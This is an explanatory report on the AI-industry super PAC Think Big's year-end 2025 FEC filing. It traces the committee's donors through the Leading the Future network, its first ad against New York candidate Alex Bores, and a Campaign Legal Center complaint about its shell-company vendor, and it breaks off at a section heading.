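# Think Big super PAC's year-end 2025 FEC report of receipts and spending

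## Think Big and the report it filed in January 2026

Think Big is a US super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It backs Democrats who favour the AI industry's policy aims and opposes Democrats who do not. On 30 January 2026 it filed its first financial report with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects campaign finance reports and enforces campaign finance law. The report covers 15 October to 31 December 2025. Its five totals appear in PAC Table 3a, a list of super PACs' finances for 2025 that the FEC (2026) generated on 17 March:

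| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Receipts | $5,500,000 |
| Disbursements | $118,353 |
| Independent expenditures (part of disbursements) | $118,350 |
| Debts owed | $0 |
| Cash at the close of the year | $5,381,648 |

Think Big spent about 2 per cent of what it took in and carried the rest into the election year. Almost all of that spending went on independent expenditures, so the committee reported practically no running costs of its own. Independent expenditures pay for messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of a named candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign.

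The FEC's table covers the whole calendar year, but Think Big did not exist before 15 October, so its totals for the year are also the totals for its first report. The closing balance is a dollar higher than subtraction gives because the figures are rounded to whole dollars. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, covered the filing the day it came in and gave the same dates, the same $5.5 million and "nearly $5.4 million" in cash. The report covers only the committee's earliest activity. Transformer's tracker page, *Think Big* (2026), put the committee's independent expenditures at $18.79 million by 1 December 2026.

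### The committee and its network

Think Big (committee number C00923417) registered with the FEC on 15 October 2025. Its treasurer, who signs its reports and is responsible for them, is Josh Vlasto, and it uses an address in Reno, Nevada. The registration date, treasurer and address appear in a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed with the FEC in May 2026 about how Think Big and a sister committee, American Mission, report their contractors. The complaint also quotes the mission stated on Think Big's website, to "back Democratic candidates who champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who do not. American Mission's website has almost the same sentence, with "Republican" in place of "Democratic".

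Both belong to a network named after its lead super PAC, Leading the Future, which registered on 15 August 2025. Later that month, Fortune (2025) described the launch of a $100 million effort, backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to support friendly candidates of both parties in national and state races. American Mission, which handles Republican races, registered on 20 August. Think Big, which handles Democratic races, registered two months later. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. As a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, it is tax-exempt, may engage in politics and generally need not name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, lists one more super PAC, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres and began running ads only in mid-October 2026.

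The same few people run these committees. Britney Gonzalez is treasurer of both Leading the Future and American Mission. Vlasto, Think Big's treasurer, also leads Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the lead committee took in $50.3 million during 2025 and paid $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December. It also gave $500,000 to Build American AI, a nonprofit, in October. (NOTUS's sentence about these gifts reads as if the nonprofit had also received $5 million.) Leading the Future spent another $539,408 on operating costs, chiefly management consultants, lawyers, a compliance firm and a pollster. Think Big's totals include very little overhead of this kind, though none of the entries ties a particular bill to Think Big.

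FEC reports cover only part of the network. Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliated groups entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. The closing balances of the three super PACs that existed at the time total about $49.6 million. The other $20 million or so is outside their reports, presumably on the nonprofit side, where the main disclosure is an annual tax return and donors can stay unnamed.

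The network's main policy aim is to replace separate state AI laws with a single federal framework. Leading the Future presents this as a matter of growth and national security, and at its launch it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws, and notes that attempts to limit those laws failed twice in Congress in 2025. Citation Needed also expects a federal framework to override stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability. A strict federal law could replace state laws without weakening their protections, but a weak one would mostly remove them. The network's aim helps explain why Think Big's first ad attacked Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and congressional candidate who wrote one of the first state AI safety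 laws.

The structure copies that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's family of super PACs. According to Citation Needed, the two networks share a strategist as well as a design. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Leading the Future*, describes Vlasto as a former adviser to Fairshake. The likeness is plain in the FEC's figures for 2025:

| Committee | Role | Receipts | Independent expenditures | Closing cash |
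|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | AI, lead committee | $50,310,579 | $0 | $39,271,172 |
| Think Big | AI, Democratic races | $5,500,000 | $118,350 | $5,381,648 |
| American Mission | AI, Republican races | $5,250,000 | $243,525 | $4,988,152 |
| Fairshake | Crypto, lead committee | $132,830,887 | $0 | $191,042,919 |
| Protect Progress | Crypto, Democratic races | $555,044 | $1,023,033 | $1,125,932 |
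| Defend American Jobs | Crypto, Republican races | $2,110,026 | $2,232,549 | $783,506 |

In both families, the lead committee holds most of the money and reports no independent expenditures, while the committees for each party buy the ads. This lets the same donors fund ads in both parties' primaries. It probably also helps with voters, since a political ad must name the committee that paid for it, and a Democrat watching a Think Big ad sees the name of a group that supports only Democrats.

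At the end of the year, the AI network held a larger share of its cash in its party committees than Fairshake's network did. Think Big and American Mission had $10.4 million between them, against $39.3 million at Leading the Future. Fairshake's two party committees had about $1.9 million, against $191 million at Fairshake itself. The AI network had already funded its party committees for the primaries, so a committee that had done only one small round of spending still had more than $5 million in the bank.

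### How to read a Form 3X

Think Big filed its report on Form 3X, which political committees other than candidates' own committees use to report what they receive, spend and hold. The FEC numbers every page of a filing, and Think Big's report begins at image number 202601309794859761. Leading the Future filed the same form on the same day, and its report is a useful example because the sums are simple.

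On the summary page, the committee adds its receipts to its opening cash and subtracts its disbursements to get its closing cash, then lists any debts underneath. Leading the Future started with $0, received $50,310,579.36 and disbursed $11,039,407.59, leaving $39,271,171.77. One column covers the reporting period and another covers the calendar year to date. The two columns match in a new committee's first report.

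The next pages break the totals down by type, each on a numbered line. Leading the Future's receipts consisted of $50.1 million in contributions (Line 11) and $210,579.36 in bank interest (Line 17). Its disbursements were operating costs (Line 21), contributions to other committees (Line 23) and "other disbursements" (Line 29), which included the gift to Build American AI. It entered zero for independent expenditures (Line 24), the line that accounts for nearly all of Think Big's spending.

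The committee itemises its receipts on Schedule A, giving each donor's name and address, the date and amount, and, for individuals, their employer and occupation. Some entries only give more detail about money already listed. Leading the Future, for example, listed $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company and then attributed half of it to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The committee's total counts that money once, but a reader who adds up all the entries will count it twice.

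On Schedule B, which covers most disbursements, committees must identify anyone they pay more than $200 in a year and give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. They report independent expenditures on Schedule E, which also lists the candidate, the office at stake and whether the message supports or opposes them. The payee on either schedule is normally the committee's direct contractor. Sub-vendors, the firms that the contractor hires, usually do not appear.

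The form separates transfers between affiliated committees from contributions between unaffiliated ones. The giving committee reports a transfer on Line 22 and a contribution on Line 23. The receiving committee reports a transfer on Line 12 and a contribution on Line 11(c). Leading the Future reported its $5 million to Think Big as a contribution on Line 23 and entered zero on Line 22.

Press accounts nevertheless call Think Big an affiliate. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) uses the word for both Think Big and American Mission, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) refers to money "routed" to "affiliated groups". The word is fair in its ordinary sense, since the groups share leaders, funding and aims. Under the FEC's narrower definition, committees are affiliated when the same person or organisation establishes, finances, maintains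 or controls them. The main consequence is that they share one set of contribution limits, so affiliation matters less for super PACs, which can accept unlimited contributions. Leading the Future's choice of line shows how it classified the payment, but does not settle whether the FEC would consider the committees affiliated.

### When donors and spending become public

Super PACs must disclose information on two schedules, and the one for donors is much slower. Under the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)* calendar, committees that report quarterly in election years file only twice a year when there is no federal election. Those reports cover activity through 30 June and 31 December, and each is due a month later. Think Big registered in October, so its first report ran through 31 December and was due on Saturday, 31 January 2026. Nossaman's *Navigating 2026 Compliance* (2026),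 a law firm's note to clients, notes that the FEC does not extend deadlines that fall on weekends. Think Big filed on Friday, 30 January.

By then, Think Big had existed for 107 days without having to name a donor. This was not irregular. Leading the Future followed the same reporting calendar, and the $25 million it received from Andreessen Horowitz on 22 August did not appear in an FEC report until 30 January.

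A committee can choose to report monthly instead, which shortens the wait. In *Compliance Reminder*, a note from the law firm Akin, Weiman encourages active PACs to do so in election years, because quarterly filers may owe extra reports before primaries and must therefore track primary dates across the country. Think Big was reporting monthly by April 2026.

Independent expenditures have shorter reporting deadlines. A committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must file a notice within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the election the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These notices list the contractor, the amount, the purpose and the candidate. For example, Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) filed on 14 February lists $124,722 of digital advertising about Bores, with payments dated the day before.

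The 24- or 48-hour reporting period starts when the message reaches the public, which can be long after the committee has paid for it. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 21 August, covers $315,803 of mail and television advertising in a Massachusetts congressional race. The payments date from 27 February, but the same entries also list 21 and 22 August, which fits the committee paying for the campaign in winter and running it in summer.

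Think Big paid for its first ad on 10 December 2025, and the rules required a notice within two days of the ad's release. Anyone following the race could therefore learn before the end of the year that Think Big was spending against Bores, and how much. The names of the people and committees funding Think Big did not appear in the FEC's public files until 30 January 2026, several weeks later.

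## Where the $5.5 million came from

Think Big reported two receipts for 2025, totalling exactly $5,500,000. The venture capitalist Ron Conway gave $500,000 on 21 October, six days after the committee registered, and Leading the Future gave $5 million, or 90.9 per cent of the total, on 15 December. The committee reported no small donations or bank interest.

### Ron Conway's gift

Conway founded the investment firm SV Angel and is a major donor to Democrats. He had also given $500,000 to Fairshake, the crypto network. According to Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025), he sent an angry email to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other crypto leaders and left the group in August 2024, after Fairshake bought $12 million of ads for the Republican challenging Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. At the time, Conway was about to meet Chuck Schumer, then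 the Senate majority leader, hoping to advance a bill the crypto industry wanted.

A year later Conway was helping to fund a network with the same design and some of the same backers. The earlier quarrel may explain his choice of committee, though this is a guess. Think Big works only in Democratic races, so his gift could not pay for ads backing a Republican, while a gift to Leading the Future could have ended up with either party's committee. The separation would still be partial, because each dollar he gives Think Big frees a dollar for Leading the Future to spend elsewhere, including on Republican races.

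For 55 days, Conway's $500,000 was all the money Think Big had received. The committee paid $118,350 for its first ad, which opposed Alex Bores, on 10 December, five days before Leading the Future's $5 million arrived. Conway's gift therefore covered the ad, with about $381,650 left over. This does not show that Conway chose the target or knew of it. Think Big may also have bought the ad because it expected much more money soon.

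NOTUS, citing the super PAC, named Conway among the main donors to Leading the Future in 2025. It named another venture capitalist, Joe Lonsdale, as well. Neither man appears in Leading the Future's report. NOTUS itself puts Conway's $500,000 in the right place further down the same article, along with a $250,000 contribution from Lonsdale Enterprises to American Mission. That contribution and $5 million from Leading the Future make up the whole of American Mission's $5.25 million in receipts for the year. (NOTUS also gives $5.25 million as American Mission's cash on hand, but the committee closed the year with $4,988,152.)

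The confusion probably arises because "Leading the Future" refers to both a committee and a network. Conway and Lonsdale gave to the network, but each gave to a committee that works in one party's races. The donors of much larger sums gave to the lead committee, which could pass their money to either side.

### Who funded Leading the Future

Leading the Future listed four contributions in its year-end report:

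| Contributor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| a16z Capital Management, LLC | 22 August 2025 | $25,000,000 |
| Perplexity | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12,500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$50,100,000** |

The committee's only other income was bank interest. All of the year's contributions came from two companies and one married couple, and had arrived by mid-September.

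The first company is the management arm of Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z. Leading the Future labeled Marc Andreessen's and Ben Horowitz's halves of the $25 million as "partnership attribution". Under FEC rules, a contribution from a partnership, or from a limited liability company taxed as one, also counts as a contribution from the partners, each for a share.

The page subtotals confirm that the money counts only once. One page lists both founders' entries and Perplexity's, but its subtotal includes only Perplexity's $100,000. Adding up every entry gives $75.1 million, 50% more than the committee received. By coincidence, Citation Needed correctly gives $75.1 million as Leading the Future's total for the whole election cycle, which includes a second $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's founders in February 2026, so the wrong total for 2025 can appear to have a reliable source.

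NOTUS names the firm among the main donors but also writes that Andreessen and Horowitz "each personally gave" $12.5 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) credits each man with the same sum. The amounts are right, but the filing records a payment by the firm's management company, divided between two partners, which doesn't support the word "personally".

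The Brockmans, by contrast, gave as individuals, though people often link their money to OpenAI. The filing lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's president and co-founder, but listing a donor's employer does not mean that the employer contributed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* describes the couple's involvement as personal and denies that the company directs Leading the Future or has any view into its operations. The filing lists no payment from OpenAI, which is consistent with that account. The committee gave no address for either Brockman and no employer or occupation for Anna Brockman, entering instead a standard phrase meaning that it had asked for the information.

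The filing lists the AI search company Perplexity as "Perplex AI Inc.", so a search for "Perplexity" will not find the entry.

### Dividing up the $5 million

No entry that Leading the Future filed shows any of these donors marking money for Think Big. Their contributions went into one pool, and the committee later paid $5 million out of it. One way to estimate each donor's part is pro rata, which assumes that each donor supplied the same share of the $5 million as of the whole pool.

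Andreessen Horowitz supplied $25 million of the $50.1 million in contributions, or 49.9 per cent. The same percentage of $5 million is about $2,495,000. The Brockmans together gave the same amount, so their share is also about $2,495,000. Perplexity's 0.2 per cent comes to about $10,000. With Conway's gift added, Think Big's receipts divide like this:

| Original source | Route to Think Big | Estimated amount |
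|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Through Leading the Future | $2,495,010 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Through Leading the Future | $2,495,010 |
| Ron Conway | Direct | $500,000 |
| Perplexity | Through Leading the Future | $9,980 |
| **Total** | | **$5,500,000** |

Only Conway's figure comes directly from a filing. The other three depend on the method. Counting the bank interest as part of the pool would lower each of the two large shares by only about $10,000, but other methods would change them much more. If Leading the Future spent its oldest money first, the entire $5 million would have come from Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity and none from the Brockmans, because the two companies gave on 22 August, three weeks before the Brockmans, and the group disbursed only $11 million all year. If it spent its newest money first, nearly all of the $5 million would have come from the Brockmans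 and none from Andreessen Horowitz.

Accountants use all three conventions for goods in a warehouse, but because the money was pooled, no fact about the bank account makes one of them correct here. The estimate does give a sense of scale. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans backed Think Big about equally, each with roughly five times Conway's contribution, and Perplexity's part was negligible. The estimate does not support a statement such as "the Brockmans paid $2.5 million to Think Big".

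### The gap between announced and reported totals

The network's public figures for 2025 are much larger than those in its filings. Leading the Future told NOTUS not only that the network had $70 million in cash but also that it had raised $125 million in the second half of the year. The FEC's figures for the three super PACs look like this:

| Committee | Receipts | Of which from Leading the Future | Closing cash |
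|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50,310,579 | n/a | $39,271,172 |
| Think Big | $5,500,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,381,648 |
| American Mission | $5,250,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,988,152 |
| **Total** | **$61,060,579** | **$10,000,000** | **$49,640,972** |

The receipts add up to $61.06 million, but that total counts $10 million twice, once when it reached Leading the Future and again when it reached the party committees. Without the two transfers, the super PACs took in $51.06 million. Bloomberg Government reported nearly the same figures on the day of the filings, with $50.8 million raised, which matches the contributions without the interest, and $49.6 million in cash. Citation Needed's combined total for the network, $80.8 million by December 2026, still double-counts some money because it leaves out Leading the Future's transfers to American Mission but includes the first $5 million to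 Think Big.

The network announced $73.9 million more in fundraising than its super PACs reported. Money held by its nonprofits could account for the $20.4 million gap in cash, but it is unlikely to explain all of the fundraising gap. If the network had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it must have spent $55 million by the end of December. The super PACs paid $1.4 million to recipients outside their own group, so the nonprofits would have had to spend more than $53 million. The one known nonprofit, Build American AI, was still setting out its plans at the end of October.

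The network seems to have counted pledges as money raised from the beginning. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million to the network and the Brockmans pledged another $50 million. Leading the Future, the network's lead committee, reported receiving half of each pledge. It had received $25.1 million when Fortune reported the $100 million launch on 26 August. By late October the network was announcing that it had raised $100 million, the sum of the two pledges, although the committee had taken in only half that in contributions.

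The other figures are consistent if the $125 million includes $50 million in unpaid pledges. Subtracting the pledges and the super PACs' $51 million leaves about $24 million for the nonprofits. They would still have had about $20 million of that in the bank at the end of the year and would have spent about $4 million, a believable amount for a few months of issue advertising.

A later announcement also suggests that the January figure of $125 million included the pledge. In April 2026, Axios reported that the network put its total at more than $140 million, about $15 million above the January figure. Yet Leading the Future alone had received $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders in the first three months of the year. If the $125 million had all been money in hand, the new total should have been at least $150 million. "More than $140 million" could still describe a total that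 high, but a group advertising its strength would normally choose the bigger number. If the January figure already included the pledge, paying it would not have raised the total.

This reconstruction is an inference, because the network does not appear to have published a breakdown of the $125 million, and NOTUS relies on the committee for that figure. The second half of the Brockmans' pledge is also unaccounted for. Citation Needed's donor list still showed the couple at $25 million in December 2026. They may not have paid the rest, or they may have given it to a nonprofit, where it would not show.

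### How far the public can follow the money

Citation Needed argues that passing money through several committees and a nonprofit "obscures the original source of the funds". The Campaign Legal Center objects more broadly to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it calls for stronger transparency rules that would make it easier to "follow the money".

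Think Big named Leading the Future as the source of $5 million of its $5.5 million in 2025 receipts. Leading the Future listed its own contributors, on two pages, in a public report filed the same afternoon, so the transfer did not delay disclosure. A reader with both reports can name every contributor behind the $5.5 million, but no one can tell how much of the $5 million came from each.

The objection is stronger for people who never open an FEC report, which is nearly everyone who sees the ads. It also applies to summaries that list only direct donors. In October 2026, Transformer's list of Think Big's top donors still had only two names, Leading the Future and Conway. A voter who read it would learn that one political committee funds another, but would have to know to look up Leading the Future's own donors. The transfer also removes the direct link between a donor and a particular race.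 The Brockmans gave to a committee that reported no independent expenditures in 2025, and no filing connects them directly with an ad against a Democrat in New York.

A persistent reader can get past most of these obstacles to convenience and precision, but not the gap in the nonprofit's funding record. The public record of Build American AI's funding stops with a $500,000 donation from Leading the Future, dated 9 October 2025. Leading the Future's other entries leave no room for the $5 million that NOTUS's account implies. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes a planned campaign that $500,000 could not have paid for, so other, unnamed donors must have supplied the rest.

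The group can run ads about candidates and still keep its donors anonymous. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit may run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or criticise that person's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the only disclosure it must make is its annual tax filing, which gives the total it raised.

All of the money that Think Big received in 2025 can be traced to named people and companies. No nonprofit gave to Leading the Future that year. If one had, the committee would have reported the nonprofit's name, but the people behind it could have stayed hidden. The network also announced about $20 million in cash beyond its super PACs' balances, and that cash can't be traced to named donors.

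## What the $118,353 paid for

Nearly all of Think Big's 2025 spending was a single payment of $118,350 to Lantern Production Consultants LLC on 10 December. It was for producing and placing digital media opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The other $3 may have been a bank charge, too small to need its own entry.

### Bores and the RAISE Act

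Bores, a state assemblyman from Manhattan, has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data analytics company Palantir from 2014 to 2019. He won his seat in 2022 and two years later drafted what became the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico article on the race, the bill addressed catastrophic harm, which Bores defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It required major AI companies to run safety checks on their products and publish the results. Bores revised it with people in the industry and dropped some of the provisions they disliked most, including third-party audits. The legislature passed it by large margins in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it soon after Think Big's ad appeared, with amendments that industry allies say scaled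 it back significantly. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, describes a law that requires AI companies to disclose how they guard against harm and to report any safety incidents.

In October 2025 Bores entered the race to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future named him as its first target the next month, calling his bill an example of the state laws that would slow American progress and help China. Micah Lasher, the assemblyman who went on to win the primary, had co-sponsored the bill but did not face the same spending, so support for it was evidently not enough to attract the network's money. Bores had written the bill and talked about it constantly in a district with many journalists.

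### The ad

The ad lasts 42 seconds. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* (2025) quotes much of the script, in which the narrator says Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The narrator also says the bill would cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe, and calls for one national policy instead. The slogan was "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress", according to a news excerpt in IFS's *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025).

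The narrator also says that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, are backing Bores. The ad shows a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores co-hosted. The story mentions that supporters of effective altruism attended. Effective altruism is a movement that uses data to direct charitable giving, and some of its members see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Bankman-Fried was one of its main funders before his conviction. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of the movement, gave Bores about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the link to Bankman-Fried is much looser than a voter would gather from the ad, which cuts from the fundraiser to a picture of him in an orange jumpsuit.

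Josh Vlasto, Think Big's treasurer, said the goal was to present Bores as an "outlier". He also told the Washington Post that Bores "just happened to be first, but he's not the last". Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, thinks the real audience was other legislators, who would learn that regulating AI could bring this kind of attack. The two accounts are compatible, because Vlasto's remark about who comes next only makes sense if other politicians are paying attention.

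The network released the ad alongside one from American Mission supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported for CNN that the two were part of a seven-figure campaign, with more to come. The committees reported spending $361,875 of that in 2025, $118,350 by Think Big and $243,525 by American Mission, and the rest of the campaign came in 2026. Think Big's entry combines the costs of production and placement without separating them. It lists only digital media, and the network gave the ad to CNN first, so many people may have heard of it through the news rather than seen it online.

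"AI billionaires, go have fun," Bores replied in a video. "We're standing up for New Yorkers." He told CNN in a statement that the billionaires were angry because he had dared to stand up to them. Early in 2026 he told NOTUS that the network's planned $100 million was like a venture capital investment for its donors, since "their returns could be trillions". He had expected the network to avoid AI because polls showed broad support for regulating it. The first ad did discuss AI, but the second, six weeks later, attacked his work at Palantir instead.

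### What the dates show about the funding

Ron Conway's $500,000 covered the cost of the ad, since Think Big had no other money yet, but the dates do not show that he meant to pay for an attack on Bores. Writing in The Nation, Bores (2026) recalls learning in a phone call on 16 November, almost four weeks after Conway's gift, that the network had made him its main enemy. Conway could have heard about the plan before Bores did.

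Bores's account also suggests that Think Big was already expecting more money. He writes that the network first pledged to spend "millions" against him and raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. That would have been around 7 December. Think Big's managers could hardly have planned to spend that much with Conway's gift alone, and Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, was well placed to know that $5 million was coming. This helps explain why a new committee spent almost a quarter of its money on one ad.

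Voters could not work any of this out at the time. Leading the Future had named Conway as a backer when the network launched in August, but Think Big did not itemise its donors until 30 January 2026, 51 days after it paid for the ad. By then it had released the second ad, which City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, said cost $326,000.

### Where the overhead went

Political committees usually need lawyers, accountants and pollsters, and Think Big reported paying for none of them in 2025. Leading the Future reported $539,408 in operating costs over the same year:

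| Payee | Services listed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prusik Partners LLC | Management and strategy consulting, legal fees, website services, travel, subscription, bank fee | $385,699 |
| Schoen Survey Research LLC | Polling | $89,000 |
| Crosby Ottenhoff Group | Compliance consulting | $37,169 |
| Wiley Rein LLP | Legal fees | $27,440 |
| Not itemised | | $100 |
| **Total** | | **$539,408** |

Prusik Partners, a company with an address in Henderson, Nevada, received more than 70 per cent of the total. Four of its seven payments each covered several services, so the report does not show how the money was split among consulting, legal fees and websites.

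Some of this work probably helped Think Big, since Vlasto has a leading role in both committees. The filings give only a loose upper limit on how much. Leading the Future had paid about $172,000 of the total before Think Big registered on 15 October, which leaves roughly $367,000 from the period when both existed. If Leading the Future had paid a bill that belonged to Think Big, FEC rules would normally treat the payment as an in-kind contribution that both committees had to report, but neither reported one. Leading the Future's only contributions to other committees were two payments of exactly $5 million, and Think Big's receipts total exactly $5.5 million. The committees may have regarded the shared work as Leading the Future's own business, or they may have shared little work.

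Think Big's age also explains part of the gap. At the end of the year it was eleven weeks old and had run one ad. American Mission, which was two months older, reported only about $18,300 in costs beyond advertising. Think Big's overhead rose quickly in January 2026, when it paid Lantern $392,250 for polling, research, consulting and other costs besides ads, starting with $52,650 on 5 January. Lantern may have begun some of that work in December, although Think Big reported no unpaid bills at the end of the year.

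### Lantern Production Consultants

Think Big's report lists only Lantern, about which little is known. It does not identify who wrote or filmed the ad, or which websites carried it.

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission, alleging that they use shell companies to hide the firms that do their work. Lantern registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, 15 days after Think Big registered with the FEC and 41 days before Lantern received the $118,350. Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, which American Mission pays for its ads, registered in Delaware on the same day as Lantern. Lantern's address in Sparks, Nevada, is a branch of a private mailbox service, and Summit Ridge's is a mail centre in Reno. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company. It found no other federal committee that had reported paying Lantern, and no sign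 that any state or local committee had paid it. Summit Ridge had one other client, a Florida state committee that Leading the Future funds.

By the end of April 2026, Think Big had paid Lantern $6,499,447, or 96.8 per cent of everything it had spent. The money covered polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. According to the Campaign Legal Center, one company rarely supplies all of these, especially a new one, so Lantern was probably passing the money to specialist firms. The year-end report recorded one payment for making and placing one ad, which is a normal job for a media company, so that report alone would not have supported this argument. The other services were added in 2026.

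The names of those firms could help enforcement as well as satisfy voters' curiosity. One way to detect illegal coordination between a super PAC and a candidate is to check whether both employ the same firm, and nobody can check that if the super PAC's reports omit the firm's name.

The Campaign Legal Center offers only a guess about the motive. In its article *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, its lawyer Saurav Ghosh suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid bad publicity for working against AI regulation. They may also have feared losing clients, since politicians often expect consultants to work for only one party and the network supports both. The same article describes a complaint against another super PAC, Lead Left, whose treasurer had personally incorporated one of its vendors. The Campaign Legal Center has not found such a direct connection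 between Think Big and Lantern.

### The law on sub-vendors

The FEC's practice of letting committees name only their direct contractors goes back to an advisory opinion that it gave Walter Mondale's presidential campaign in 1983. The FEC decided that the campaign did not have to itemise what its media firm paid to others while carrying out its contract. It based the decision on several facts about the firm, which the Campaign Legal Center compares with what it knows about Lantern:

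| Mondale's media firm | Lantern |
|---|---|
| Was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it | Public records do not reveal its officers or employees |
| Negotiated its contract at arm's length | Its contract is not public, but it registered two weeks after Think Big and has no other known client |
| Did not have to devote its full efforts to the campaign and expected to have other clients | Has no website and does not advertise for clients |

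Lantern's apparent lack of other clients is the best evidence in the complaint, but it is not conclusive because campaign finance records would not show work for private companies. The Campaign Legal Center has only circumstantial evidence about staffing and negotiations, such as the shared registration date. It concludes that people associated with the network "almost certainly had a hand" in creating both companies, but does not identify any of them.

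The FEC had more evidence in the later cases that narrowed the Mondale opinion. Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid vendors through a firm that one of its officials had started and that worked out of its headquarters. The FEC concluded that the firm was not separate enough from the campaign for the campaign to report only its payments to the firm, and the case was settled in 1998. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted routing payments for phone banks through his media firm to hide his campaign's dealings with a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay Iowa state senator Kent Sorenson for his support, and settled in 2017.

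The objection in the Jenkins and Sorenson cases was that the vendor merely passed the money along. Jenkins's media firm had nothing to do with the phone banks, and Sorenson did no work for Bachmann's vendor. The objection in Stockman's case was that his vendor was not independent of the campaign. The Campaign Legal Center makes both objections to Lantern, calling it a "payment clearinghouse" and an extension of Think Big.

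Three FEC commissioners have since argued that only the conduit objection counts. They did so in Matter Under Review (MUR) 7784, which concerned Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and related committees. The Campaign Legal Center (2022) said in a later lawsuit that the committees had hidden more than $750 million in spending by paying a company that campaign officials had apparently created and controlled. In June 2022 Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor voted to dismiss the complaint. They wrote that a committee must report sub-vendors only when the direct payee is "merely a conduit for the intended recipient of the funds". They also called the rules uncertain, citing the Campaign Legal Center's own petition for broader rules as evidence. The Campaign Legal Center considers their reading legally wrong and sued the FEC over the dismissal. In May 2026 it described the litigation as ongoing.

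If the FEC followed the three commissioners, the outcome for Think Big would depend on what Lantern does with the money. If Lantern hires and supervises the people who make the ads, it would be more than a conduit, and Think Big's reports would be complete even if Think Big's managers controlled Lantern. But if Lantern just forwards payments to firms that take instructions from Think Big, the reports would break the rules on either reading. The public evidence does not show which is true. The Campaign Legal Center is asking the FEC to find "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, which is the threshold for opening an investigation, not a finding of guilt.

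### A complaint without a quorum

The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or penalise a violation, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. Only two of its six seats were filled when the complaint arrived. The agency had lost its quorum in spring 2025, months before Think Big existed, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Trainor left later that year to run for Congress.

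Neither super PAC appears to have responded publicly to the complaint. The law gives the subjects of a complaint 15 days to respond before the FEC can act, but the case file stays confidential until the case closes, so they may have replied privately.

In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the FEC back to four members. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee approved them along party lines on 1 December and that the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. With four members, the FEC would need a unanimous vote to investigate Think Big, so one commissioner could stop the case if they agreed with the 2022 reading and saw Lantern as more than a conduit.

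The FEC will probably take up older cases first. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the agency has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and that about a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. For Think Big's first report, that limit falls in January 2031.

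## What happened to the $5.4 million left over

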